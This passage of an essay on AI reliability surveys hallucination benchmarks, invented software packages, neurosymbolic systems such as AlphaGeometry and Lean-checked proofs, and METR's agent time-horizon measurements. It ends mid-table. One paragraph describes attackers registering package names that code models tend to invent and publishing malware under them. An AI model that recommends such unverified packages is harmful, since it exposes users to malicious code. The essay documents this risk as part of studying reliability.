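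The group also tested a simple remedy on four leading models. The model answers twice, checks whether the answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9%. It also cut right answers from 71% to 61%, which would give a company that competes on accuracy a reason to leave the remedy out.

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can guess or decline accordingly. This seems sensible, but their results suggest that it won't be enough. When they told the four models that a wrong answer would lose the equivalent of 3 points, all four scored below zero without the remedy, which is worse than if they had declined every question. They answered too often even when told the penalty, so bad calibration was a problem as well as bad rewards.

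*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared older and newer models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography. The newer models got more answers right, but they became less reliable in two ways. Older models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, while newer ones tended to give plausible wrong answers, which human checkers often missed. And although the models did better on questions that people find easy, users couldn't safely skip checking even the easiest ones. The newer models were more reliable in another respect, because rewording a question changed their answers less.

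Those models are now old, and GPT-5-mini's many refusals show that developers can reverse the decline in avoidance. The lack of a safe region of easy questions is harder to fix, because users can't send only the difficult cases to a clerk, as the invoice office did with handwriting.

### How often models invent facts in 2026

The broadest current measurement is AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs it, gives a model 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and scales the total from −100 to 100. Shortly after its November 2025 launch, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best score was 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The best score rose to 33 by spring 2026 and 44 by autumn, when Artificial Analysis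 listed GPT-6 Astra first. The company revised the test during this period, so these scores may not be strictly comparable.

The test's "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. It therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it can't give the right one. Subtracting the overall score from the percentage of right answers gives the percentage of all questions answered wrongly, to within about a point. The table uses this calculation for the models with the most right answers in each season.

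| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (spring 2026) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (autumn 2026) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |

The share of wrong answers fell by about a third, mainly because the newer model could answer more of the questions. It still gave wrong answers to most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, rather than declining them. The lowest hallucination rate in the autumn was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that declines almost every question it can't answer. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a more interesting result for an unreleased Google model that gets at least 45% of the questions right. A rate of 4.2% would mean wrong answers to at most 2.3% of all questions, about a tenth of Claude Fable 5.1's figure. This rests on one trade-news article, but if it holds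 up, it would be the best evidence yet that a model can answer many questions correctly and also decline most of the questions it can't answer.

Other researchers ask models about things that don't exist, so any substantive answer is invented. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models had to classify 200 made-up species of microbe and could answer "NA". The worst model invented an answer for 92% of them and the best, GPT-5-nano, for 0.5%. The larger GPT-5 correctly answered "NA" for 97.5%, so size wasn't the most important factor.

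The wording of a question also affects how often models invent answers. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that six mostly small, openly available models invented an answer 33.4% of the time when asked what a non-existent term means, but only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it exists. This fits the argument that generating valid statements is harder than recognising them. However, the models that declined to answer most often about non-existent terms also tended to decline more often about real ones.

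Invented academic references have become much rarer. Researchers gave 20 models the prompts that had exposed 50 known quirks of earlier models, and the newest models almost never made up a source, according to *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, UA.News' summary of a report in *Nature*. The analysis had not been peer reviewed. The number of court cases involving AI-generated errors also fell in the second and third quarters of 2026, Keckley (2026) reports in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, though that number depends on lawyers' habits as well as on the models.

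Chatbots still make occasional errors on everyday questions. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the answers were usually right but sometimes changed from day to day, though it gives no overall error rate. In mid-September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, complained that the chatbots gave right and outdated answers in the same confident tone.

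Programming offers the closest comparison over time and shows the least improvement. Models that write code sometimes tell the user to install a software package that doesn't exist. A 2024 study by Spracklen and colleagues found that commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and openly available models invented 21.7%. The best single model's rate was 3.59%. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models, checked the package names in nearly 200,000 responses against the live registries, and found rates from 3.6% to 5.0%. The one openly available model, at 4.8%, had caught up with the commercial models, whose rates had hardly changed in two years.

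Churilov's result may slightly understate how well the newer models can do, because he ran several with little or no extra reasoning, and two were their makers' smaller models. But his stricter checks lowered every model's rate by about a fifth compared with his earlier method, which was closer to the 2024 study's. The older figures were not corrected this way, so the real trend could be flat or slightly upward.

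Checking each name against a registry before installing it would catch most invented packages, but an attacker can register a name that models tend to invent and publish malware under it. The five models had 104 invented names in common. Within six months, about 1% of the invented names had become real packages, one of which contained malware.

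## 2018 to 2026: combining neural networks with symbolic methods

In one of the simplest hybrid systems, a neural network proposes a package name and an ordinary program rejects it if it isn't in a registry. Gary Marcus has argued for some thirty years that AI needs much deeper combinations of networks and symbols. Hybrids have since produced some of AI's most impressive results, but networks without symbolic tools have matched some of them, so people still disagree about whether he was right.

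### Marcus's ten concerns and his proposal

Marcus's 2018 critique, *Deep learning*, listed ten concerns. Seven are mainly about what networks can learn or what people can learn from them. He thought networks need too much data, transfer poorly to new situations, handle nested structure badly and struggle with inferences that a text doesn't spell out. He also thought they are opaque, make little use of prior knowledge and don't distinguish causes from correlations.

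The other three concerns are about reliability: deep learning works best in a stable world, its answers "often cannot be fully trusted", and engineers find it hard to build on. Marcus borrowed a comparison with aircraft engines, which engineers assemble from simpler parts whose performance they can guarantee. Nobody can guarantee how a trained network will perform on new data. The concern about transfer is also partly about reliability. In one experiment he cited, sixteen reading systems answered questions about passages of text, and their average accuracy fell from 75% to 36% when researchers added a distracting sentence to the passages.

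The concerns about capability have held up less well than the three about reliability, which still describe real problems. Marcus thought deep learning had little to offer on common-sense questions, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, but current chatbots answer such questions easily.

In 2018, Marcus wanted engineers to keep using deep learning but combine it with symbolic systems. He called deep learning a power screwdriver in a world that also needs hammers and wrenches. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) explained what symbols would add. An operation over variables works for every value, as Marcus had long argued, whereas one trained network could add as many as six ones correctly but failed with seven or more. But symbolic operations don't include a good way of learning, which networks provide.

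Besides a hybrid design, Marcus proposed large stores of abstract knowledge, much of it about causes, methods for reasoning with that knowledge, and explicit models of the world that a system updates as things change. One of GPT-2's mistakes shows why he wanted such models. Given a story about clothes left at the dry cleaner's and asked where they were, GPT-2 answered "at my mom's house." Marcus predicted that systems without these internal models would "forever resemble GPT-2".

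### The bitter lesson and learned symbols

The best-known argument against building human knowledge into AI is Rich Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building in what they know about a subject. This helps at first, but then a more general method overtakes theirs by using far more computing. In 1997, for example, a chess program beat the world champion through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Sutton found the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and vision. He concluded that people should build in methods of discovery rather than what they have already discovered.

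Marcus replied that Sutton's examples were closed tasks with fixed rules or categories, while common sense is open-ended. This was a good reply in 2020, but it is weaker now that language models have gained a great deal of common sense from text and computing power.

However, Sutton named two methods that keep improving with more computing, and one of them was search. A program that searches a tree of legal moves is symbolic by Marcus's definition, so AlphaGo supports both their views. They disagree about how much knowledge of the world people should write into programs by hand. Sutton hasn't changed his position. *Scientific American*'s 2025 article *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, reprinted from *Nature*, quotes him as saying that adding a more "manually crafted" symbolic element is probably a mistake.

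In 2022, the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun replied differently in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*. They agreed that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols, but thought networks could learn to do it from examples. They also objected to adding a symbolic module by hand, because a strict rule, like the old threshold units, usually gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Engineers can work around this by adding the module after training or using its output as a reward.

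Browning and LeCun conceded that the networks of 2022 did not handle symbols reliably. The image generator DALL-E, for example, sometimes drew a pink beagle when asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel. They thought deep learning could overcome this problem, but Marcus considered it a fundamental limit. He called their acceptance of symbol manipulation a "monumental concession". *Whither Symbols?* (2025) goes further than they did, arguing that recent networks undermine the historical arguments that even human minds use symbols. One of its examples is a language model that coins well-formed new words such as "Brazilianisms".

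### A network that guides a search

AlphaGo chose its moves in four steps.

1. A network gave each legal move a probability of being the one a strong player would choose.
2. A search program tried out the promising moves, then the promising replies to them, and so on, building a tree of possible games.
3. Another network estimated the chance of winning from the positions the search reached.
4. The program averaged these estimates back up the tree, spent more time on the branches that looked best, and finally played the move it had examined most.

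The network makes the search practical by reducing the number of moves it has to consider. A Go position has roughly 250 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead means examining 250⁴, or about 3.9 billion, sequences. If the network narrows the choice to five moves each time, only 625 sequences remain.

The symbolic part of AlphaGo rules out illegal moves and catches many blunders that an opponent could punish within the range of the search. It doesn't correct the network's misjudgement of the positions where the search stops, and it barely examines strong replies to which the network assigns a very low probability. KataGo has the same design, and it still had trouble with rings of stones even when it searched millions of positions.

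DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, released in January 2024, relies more on its symbolic part. A program called a deduction engine uses a fixed set of geometry rules to list everything that follows from a problem's premises. If the list doesn't include the statement to be proved, a language model adds a point or line to the diagram, and the engine runs again.

Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. The engine can't deduce anything useful from the premises alone. The language model then adds a point D, the midpoint of BC. The triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so the engine deduces that they are congruent and that the angles at B and C are equal. The model learned which points to add from about 100 million artificial examples that DeepMind produced with the engine.

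AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, the leading contest for school pupils. Its symbolic engine alone solved 14, and GPT-4, when asked to write proofs directly, solved none. These comparisons are close to the fair test of a hybrid, which is to remove one half and measure the change. With the networks available in early 2024, both halves contributed substantially.

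AlphaGeometry's failures are also easier to handle than a chatbot's. Every deduction follows a valid rule, so when the language model fails to suggest a useful point, the user gets no proof instead of a wrong one. AlphaGeometry resembles the invoice reader that fails only on handwriting, except that the user can also see which problems it failed to solve. People translated the test problems into the engine's notation, and the engine can't detect mistakes in that translation.

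### A language model that runs code

A language model can also write a program, run it and report the result. Scientific American gives the example of the Program-Aided Language model, or PAL, which turns a question into Python code, uses Python to compute the answer and puts the answer into words. OpenAI added a similar feature, called "code interpreter", to ChatGPT in 2023.

Luyu Gao and colleagues tested PAL on school arithmetic problems in 2022. A model solved 65.6% of them when it reasoned in words and 72.0% when it wrote programs. When the researchers replaced the numbers in the problems with much larger ones, the score for reasoning in words fell to 23.1%, but the score for programs fell only to 61.2%. Larger numbers shouldn't matter to someone who knows the method, so writing programs mainly made the model more robust.

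Programs help even more when a solution has many steps. Marcus's 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* describes an experiment by Apple researchers on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. Models that had to write out every move failed at eight discs. The shortest solution has 2⁸ − 1 = 255 moves, so a model with a 1% chance of error on each move that never corrected itself would finish only about 8% of the time (0.99²⁵⁵). A program of a few lines can generate all 255 moves without error. Another group found that models did much better when they could use code.

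Running code does not remove mistakes in understanding the question. Suppose a coat costs £80 after a 20% reduction, and someone asks for the original price. A model might write either of these programs:

price = 80 × 1.2

price = 80 ÷ 0.8

Python does the arithmetic in both programs correctly. The first gives £96 and the second gives £100, the correct answer. The wrong program runs without an error message, so someone who sees that the model "used Python" may trust the £96 more than they should.

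### A language model whose proofs a computer checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from results it has already accepted. If a step fails, a language model can use the error message to try again. DeepMind also used Lean's checks to train AlphaProof, announced in July 2024, by rewarding it for proofs that passed.

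A checker can make a very unreliable model useful. If a model finds a valid proof of some theorem in only 2% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, 200 of them will include at least one valid proof 98% of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). Without a checker, a mathematician would have to find about four valid proofs among 196 invalid ones. Lean can check every attempt and pick out the valid ones, so the model only has to be right once. A majority vote couldn't do this, because it works only when the model is right more often than it makes any one mistake.

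Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement. It can't guarantee that the formal statement means what its author intended. Take Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. It claims that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, such as 10 = 3 + 7. A correct formal version says this:

For every even n > 2, there are p and q such that p is prime **and** q is prime **and** p + q = n.

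A careless author might write this instead:

For every even n > 2, there are p and q such that **if** p and q are prime, **then** p + q = n.

The second version is trivial to prove by choosing 1 for both p and q. Since 1 isn't prime, the condition is false, and in logic an "if … then" statement with a false condition is true. Lean would accept a one-line proof even if the author had named the theorem "goldbach", but we would learn nothing about primes from it.

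*AI for Mathematics*, an online digest, uses the term "semantic review" for a person's check that a formal statement captures the intended mathematics. This is easy here, but a statement in research mathematics may depend on many definitions, any of which could contain a similar mistake. Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is new or interesting.

### Mathematics with and without a checker

Mathematics offers the best evidence about hybrids because researchers have attempted similar problems with and without formal proofs.

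| Result | Form of the proofs | Outcome | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 Olympiad | Formal | 4 of 6 problems, 28 of 42 points | Computer, after people translated the problems |
| OpenAI model, 2025 Olympiad problems | Plain language | 5 of 6 problems, 35 of 42 points | Three former Olympiad winners |
| Google's Gemini Deep Think, 2025 Olympiad | Plain language | 5 of 6 problems, 35 of 42 points | The Olympiad's own graders |
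| OpenAI, ten open problems, August 2026 | Plain language, with formal versions of all ten | Ten claimed solutions | Computer |
| OpenAI, 722 manuscripts, October 2026 | Plain language, with formal versions of about 42% of the main results | Claims about hundreds of open problems | Computer for the formal part, readers for the rest |

DeepMind's two systems finished one point short of a gold medal in 2024, with full marks on four problems and none on the other two. They took up to three days on a problem, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) predicted that generative AI like ChatGPT would "soon flame out", which has not happened so far.

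A year later, general-purpose language models did better without formal proofs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, OpenAI's model worked within the contestants' time limits and had no internet access, code or other tools. Prediction markets had put the chance of an AI winning gold by the end of 2025 below 20%.

This wasn't a controlled comparison, because the problems were different, the networks were a year newer, and OpenAI didn't publish its training method, which might have included automatic checkers. Marcus called the result impressive and asked how the model differed from earlier ones and how much each problem had cost to solve. Still, performance didn't collapse when OpenAI took the tools away, which is hard to reconcile with the view that networks can't sustain a long argument without using symbolic tools as they work.

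Formal checking still mattered for showing that the answers were right, because open problems don't come with the expert graders and known solutions of an Olympiad. When OpenAI tried ten research-level problems in February 2026, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. For the ten solutions it announced in August, described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model also translated every argument into Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that these files contained no "sorry", which marks an unproved step in Lean. Since the model wrote the formal versions, people still had to check that it had formalised the right statements.

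The October release was much larger and less thoroughly checked. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports. Nearly all of them came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

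Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that a day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof. It also revised fourteen others, some to repair proofs or arguments and some to clarify conditions. Lean catches this kind of error, so the proof had presumably not been checked in Lean.

The 17 changed manuscripts are 2.4% of the 722, but the error rate could be higher or lower, because specialists had hardly begun to read the collection and some changes may have improved sound proofs. The failure rate can't be calculated from the 4,000 problems either, because the company published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A low share of published results could mean that the model often failed to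 find a proof or that it often found a wrong one, and the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the next manuscript.

Over these two years, the checker became less important for finding proofs but remained important for trusting them. Marcus's arguments of 2018 and 2020 were about both, and the evidence from mathematics now contradicts him on finding proofs and largely supports him on trusting them.

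### What counts as a hybrid

Marcus thinks the argument is over. In his 2025 essay, he points out that models scored much higher on a difficult general exam when they had tools. But xAI's tools for Grok 4 included web search as well as Python, and looking up a fact is different from reasoning with symbols.

In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus then made the bolder claim that Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, was better than its predecessors because it was neuro-symbolic and not because of scaling. He called this "massive vindication". As evidence, he pointed to a 3,167-line file in its leaked source code with 486 branch points, much of it a large set of if-then rules.

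The number of branches doesn't show how much they contribute, because any program that opens files and asks for permission needs many if-then rules, even one with no AI. A better test is to change the network and the surrounding software separately, and results on ARC-AGI-3 allow a rough version of that comparison. With the standard software, better models raised the top score by about 62 points in six months. Changing only the software around GPT-6 Astra then added another 37 points. Conventional software clearly matters, as Marcus holds, but better networks contributed more.

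Critics think Marcus has changed his claim. In *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, an online discussion of his 2025 essay, one commenter paraphrases his argument as "Python is symbolic, so I was right all along!" and calls it a surrender. The commenter adds that if giving a model Python is a win for Marcus, AI companies have been winning for him since 2022.

This is unfair in one respect, because Marcus didn't invent a broad definition after the fact. He asked for hybrids in 2018 and listed AlphaGo and Google Search as examples in 2020. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, also considers a language model with a code interpreter obviously neuro-symbolic. And Marcus had real opponents, including Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that combining the two approaches was like adding electricity to a petrol engine when you could build an electric car. Anyone who thought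 that networks should do without symbolic tools altogether has lost the argument, at least for products people use today.

But the critics are right that the broad definition makes the claim very hard to test. Browning and LeCun had already called it "semantics" to ask whether the code that implements a network makes the system a hybrid. Marcus did say that a successful network in which no part corresponds to symbol manipulation would refute his claim. If any part did correspond, he would count it as a victory for symbols, even if the network had learned it by itself.

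Researchers can't yet run that test on a large model, and the result may not settle much of the disagreement if they do. In OpenAI's small sparse network, the circuit for closing quotation marks stored the type of the opening mark and copied it to the end of the text. Marcus could accurately call that a variable with a value, and Browning and LeCun could also accurately call it a learned ability that nobody built in.

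The evidence supports a fairly modest version of the hybrid claim. Where people can state the rules of a task exactly, a program that applies those rules makes a network more robust and can stop certain errors completely. Go, Python and Lean all have such rules, and people only have to write them once. The evidence is against the stronger claim that networks can't reason at length without built-in symbolic machinery. It also gives little support to the rest of Marcus's 2020 programme, since today's leading models gained their common sense without a hand-built store of it and no longer resemble GPT-2. Marcus still expects the programme to succeed and says hybrids are only its starting point.

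### Tasks without a checkable answer

For most tasks people give AI, no program can check the answer the way Lean checks a proof. For example, no program can certify that a summary is fair or that medical advice is wise. There is little evidence that hybrids are more reliable at such tasks.

Jiayuan Mao, a researcher at MIT, combined a neural network that recognised objects with a symbolic program that answered questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. She told *Nature* that a network alone needed 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, while her hybrid needed 70,000, and reached 92% with only 7,000. Another of her hybrids did far better than a purely neural system at guiding a robot that met unfamiliar objects while washing dishes or making tea. That is good evidence of robustness to new surroundings, though the results of these tasks, such as whether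 a cup is clean, are still fairly easy to check.

Timothy Duggan and colleagues compared a hybrid controller for a simulated robot arm with purely neural ones on the Tower of Hanoi. With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time, while the best neural system succeeded 34% of the time. Marcus writes in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that the hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy. But he notes that its designers built it for this purpose, and the Tower of Hanoi has exact rules.

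Waymo's cars might be the best example of a hybrid in an open-ended setting, since they combine networks with maps and other conventional software. Their injury record compares well with human drivers', but nobody has published a comparison with the same cars without the symbolic parts. Conventional code can also make a system less reliable, as it did in Uber's test car when a programmed rule discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions.

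Writing rules for everyday life is difficult, as it was for Cyc. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, told Scientific American that such rules have many exceptions. For example, not all parents love their children. A language model could translate ordinary sentences into symbols as they come up, but the system would then depend on the translation being accurate. In 2023 Marcus and Cyc's founder, Douglas Lenat, described asking GPT-3 to express a question in Cyc's formal language. The question was whether someone had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. GPT-3's answer looked right at first, but it had the date touching the object. Newer models translate much better, as their Lean proofs show, but an inference engine still can't detect a false premise, so it will draw logically valid conclusions from a mistranslated sentence.

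## 2024 to 2026: agents and the gap between capability and reliability

An agent can make an early mistake and build on it, for example by booking a flight for the wrong day and then a hotel for the wrong night. Long tasks therefore reveal unreliability that goes unnoticed when a model answers short questions.

### Errors over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task. It then completes n steps with probability

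pⁿ

An agent with a 99% success rate per step completes a 100-step job 37% of the time, while one with a 99.9% success rate per step completes it 90% of the time. A test of single steps would hardly distinguish the two agents.

This is the formula behind Yann LeCun's failed prediction about long answers, which overlooked that models often correct themselves. Correction matters just as much for agents. If an agent makes a mistake at a given step with probability e, and later repairs a share r of its mistakes, the chance that the step does lasting damage is

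e × (1 − r)

With e at 1% and r at 90%, this is 0.1%, so 100 steps again succeed 90% of the time, as they would if the agent made a tenth as many mistakes and repaired none.

To repair a mistake, an agent needs a sign that something has gone wrong and a way to undo it. An agent writing code can see that a test has failed and change the code, but one that sends a refund to the wrong customer may not find out or be able to get the money back.

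Agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, read 63 failed runs by an older GPT-4 model and a newer model. The newer model was much more likely to adapt after a mistake instead of repeating an action that hadn't worked. But agents still seemed to struggle when they got no clear feedback or had to look for relevant information themselves.

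### The time horizon and the constant failure rate

METR's main measure of agents is the time horizon. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, defines it as the length of task an agent should complete with a given probability. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour should complete half of the tasks that take an expert an hour.

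To find the horizon, METR gives an agent many tasks of known length, most of them in software, and fits a curve to the results:

success = 1 / (1 + (t / T₅₀)^β)

Here t is the human time, T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizon grew at almost the same rate but was four to six times shorter. The study had too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon with confidence.

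A simpler formula fitted the early data about as well. The philosopher Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

success = 2^(−t / T₅₀)

If an agent has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, independently of the other days, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. By the same reasoning, its 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times its 50% horizon. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes.

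By the same calculation, the horizon gets much shorter as the required success rate rises. The table gives the horizon for each success rate and the time it would take to reach today's 50% horizon. Ord assumed that horizons double every seven months. The last column assumes four months, which is closer to the recent trend.

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Delay, doubling every 7 months | Delay, doubling every 4 months |
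|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | About 1 year | About 6 months |
| 90% | 1/7 | About 2 years | About 11 months |
| 99% | 1/70 | About 4 years | About 2 years |
| 99.9% | 1/700 | About 6 years | About 3 years |

Ord thought the good fit was indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He stressed that the pattern might not hold for other kinds of task.

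### Claude Opus 4.5 and the 80% horizon

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, did not fit the constant-rate formula. Using its original set of tasks, METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. From that, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27 minutes. On 27-minute tasks, the agent's estimated failure rate was therefore 20%, about three times the 6% that the formula predicts.

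Part of the gap may be due to chance. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. At the lower end, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 35 minutes, close to the measured value.

Another explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose the agent's half-life is 20 minutes on 30% of tasks of each length and 10 hours on the other 70%. It would then succeed on 80% of 27-minute tasks and 50% of tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes. These match METR's two figures, even though the failure rate within each task is constant.

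It's also possible that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, for example because the riskiest decisions come early. Gus Hamilton tested this with a standard formula from survival analysis, the Weibull curve:

success = e^(−(t / s)^k)

The constant s sets the timescale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, which led Ord to abandon the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026. With k at 0.6, a typical value for AI models, Claude Opus 4.5 should have an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes. This is closer to the measured 27 minutes than the 93 minutes predicted by a constant rate, but still well above it. Ord was puzzled that the estimate of k for this model was no lower than for the others, and suspected noise.

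But a curve of this kind can't show whether an agent's failure rate falls during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that if a curve of METR's type puts the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, some mix of tasks, each with a constant failure rate, produces exactly the same curve. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

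If an agent's failure rate is constant, completing one task four times in a row is exactly as hard as completing a task four times as long. This remains true when some tasks are harder than others, so the horizon for four successes in four runs should be four times shorter than the ordinary horizon. According to Zhao, Alfredo Merlet Echavarría found in METR's data that it was only about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter. Runs of the same task therefore have the same outcome more often than a constant failure rate predicts.

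This suggests that the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's revised view. Zhao's analysis found no model whose rate clearly fell. In the older of METR's two data releases, the results for all five of the strongest models were evidence against a falling rate. The same was true for nine of the ten strongest models in the newer release, but for none of the ten when Zhao kept only tasks on which METR had timed people. The results might also mean that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time people need for it. Zhao's paper is a preprint, AI assistants did much of its mathematics and programming, and it depends on assumptions that can't be checked with METR's data. A better experiment would give agents the same task at several lengths.

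The choice of formula matters most at the high success rates that employers and customers usually want. For a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the constant rate implies a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 implies about 15 seconds. Ord called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", which seems right whichever formula is better.

Agents' failures also tend to be concentrated in particular tasks. In METR's data, 83% of sets of repeated runs on the same task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. So on these tasks agents are a little like the invoice reader that failed only on handwriting, except that the tasks they fail are harder to recognize.

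### Time horizons through November 2026

AI agents can now complete much longer tasks than they could in 2023. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates of the task length they can handle, measured by how long the tasks take people, as 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's confidence interval for the last estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours because the agent had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving too few failures to put an upper limit on its ability. In May, Claude Mythos Preview completed some tasks that take people roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, and METR again warned that measurements at that level were noisy.

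On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new set of measurements that added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. Those two figures are less certain than the general trend because they come from a technology site that was citing another news outlet.

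Models did less well on the new open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Critics had long complained that METR's tasks were too tidy. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences from real work that METR had acknowledged. A computer could score every task, no other agents were involved, resources were seldom tight, and mistakes were penalized in very few tasks. This last difference matters most for reliability, because an agent that can retry without penalty will look better at recovering from mistakes than one that has done something it can't undo, such as emailing a customer.

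Some evidence suggests that horizons grow more slowly in real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites OpenAI's data on how its own staff use agents for research. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that these agents completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart would suggest. The data cover one company over a few months and may partly reflect which tasks the staff chose to hand over, but this kind of evidence matters most to anyone who wants to use an agent at work.

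### Measuring reliability separately

METR's horizon combines the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do with how often it succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured reliability separately and presented the results at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

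The Princeton group used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and run code. People get more than 90% of them right. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. Another group had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used the other 26.

Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded every task five ways, imitating the typos and abbreviations of real users. They also made some software tools fail and changed the format of the data tools returned, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. A separate language model checked the records of the agents' actions for broken rules.

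From all this they calculated twelve metrics.

| Property | Metric | What it compares or counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure across runs | Low in all models |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Kinds of action across runs | Fairly similar |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Sequence of actions across runs | Much less similar |
| Consistency | Resources | Cost, time and tool use across runs | Variable, mostly on GAIA |
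| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with and without tool failures | Near the maximum |
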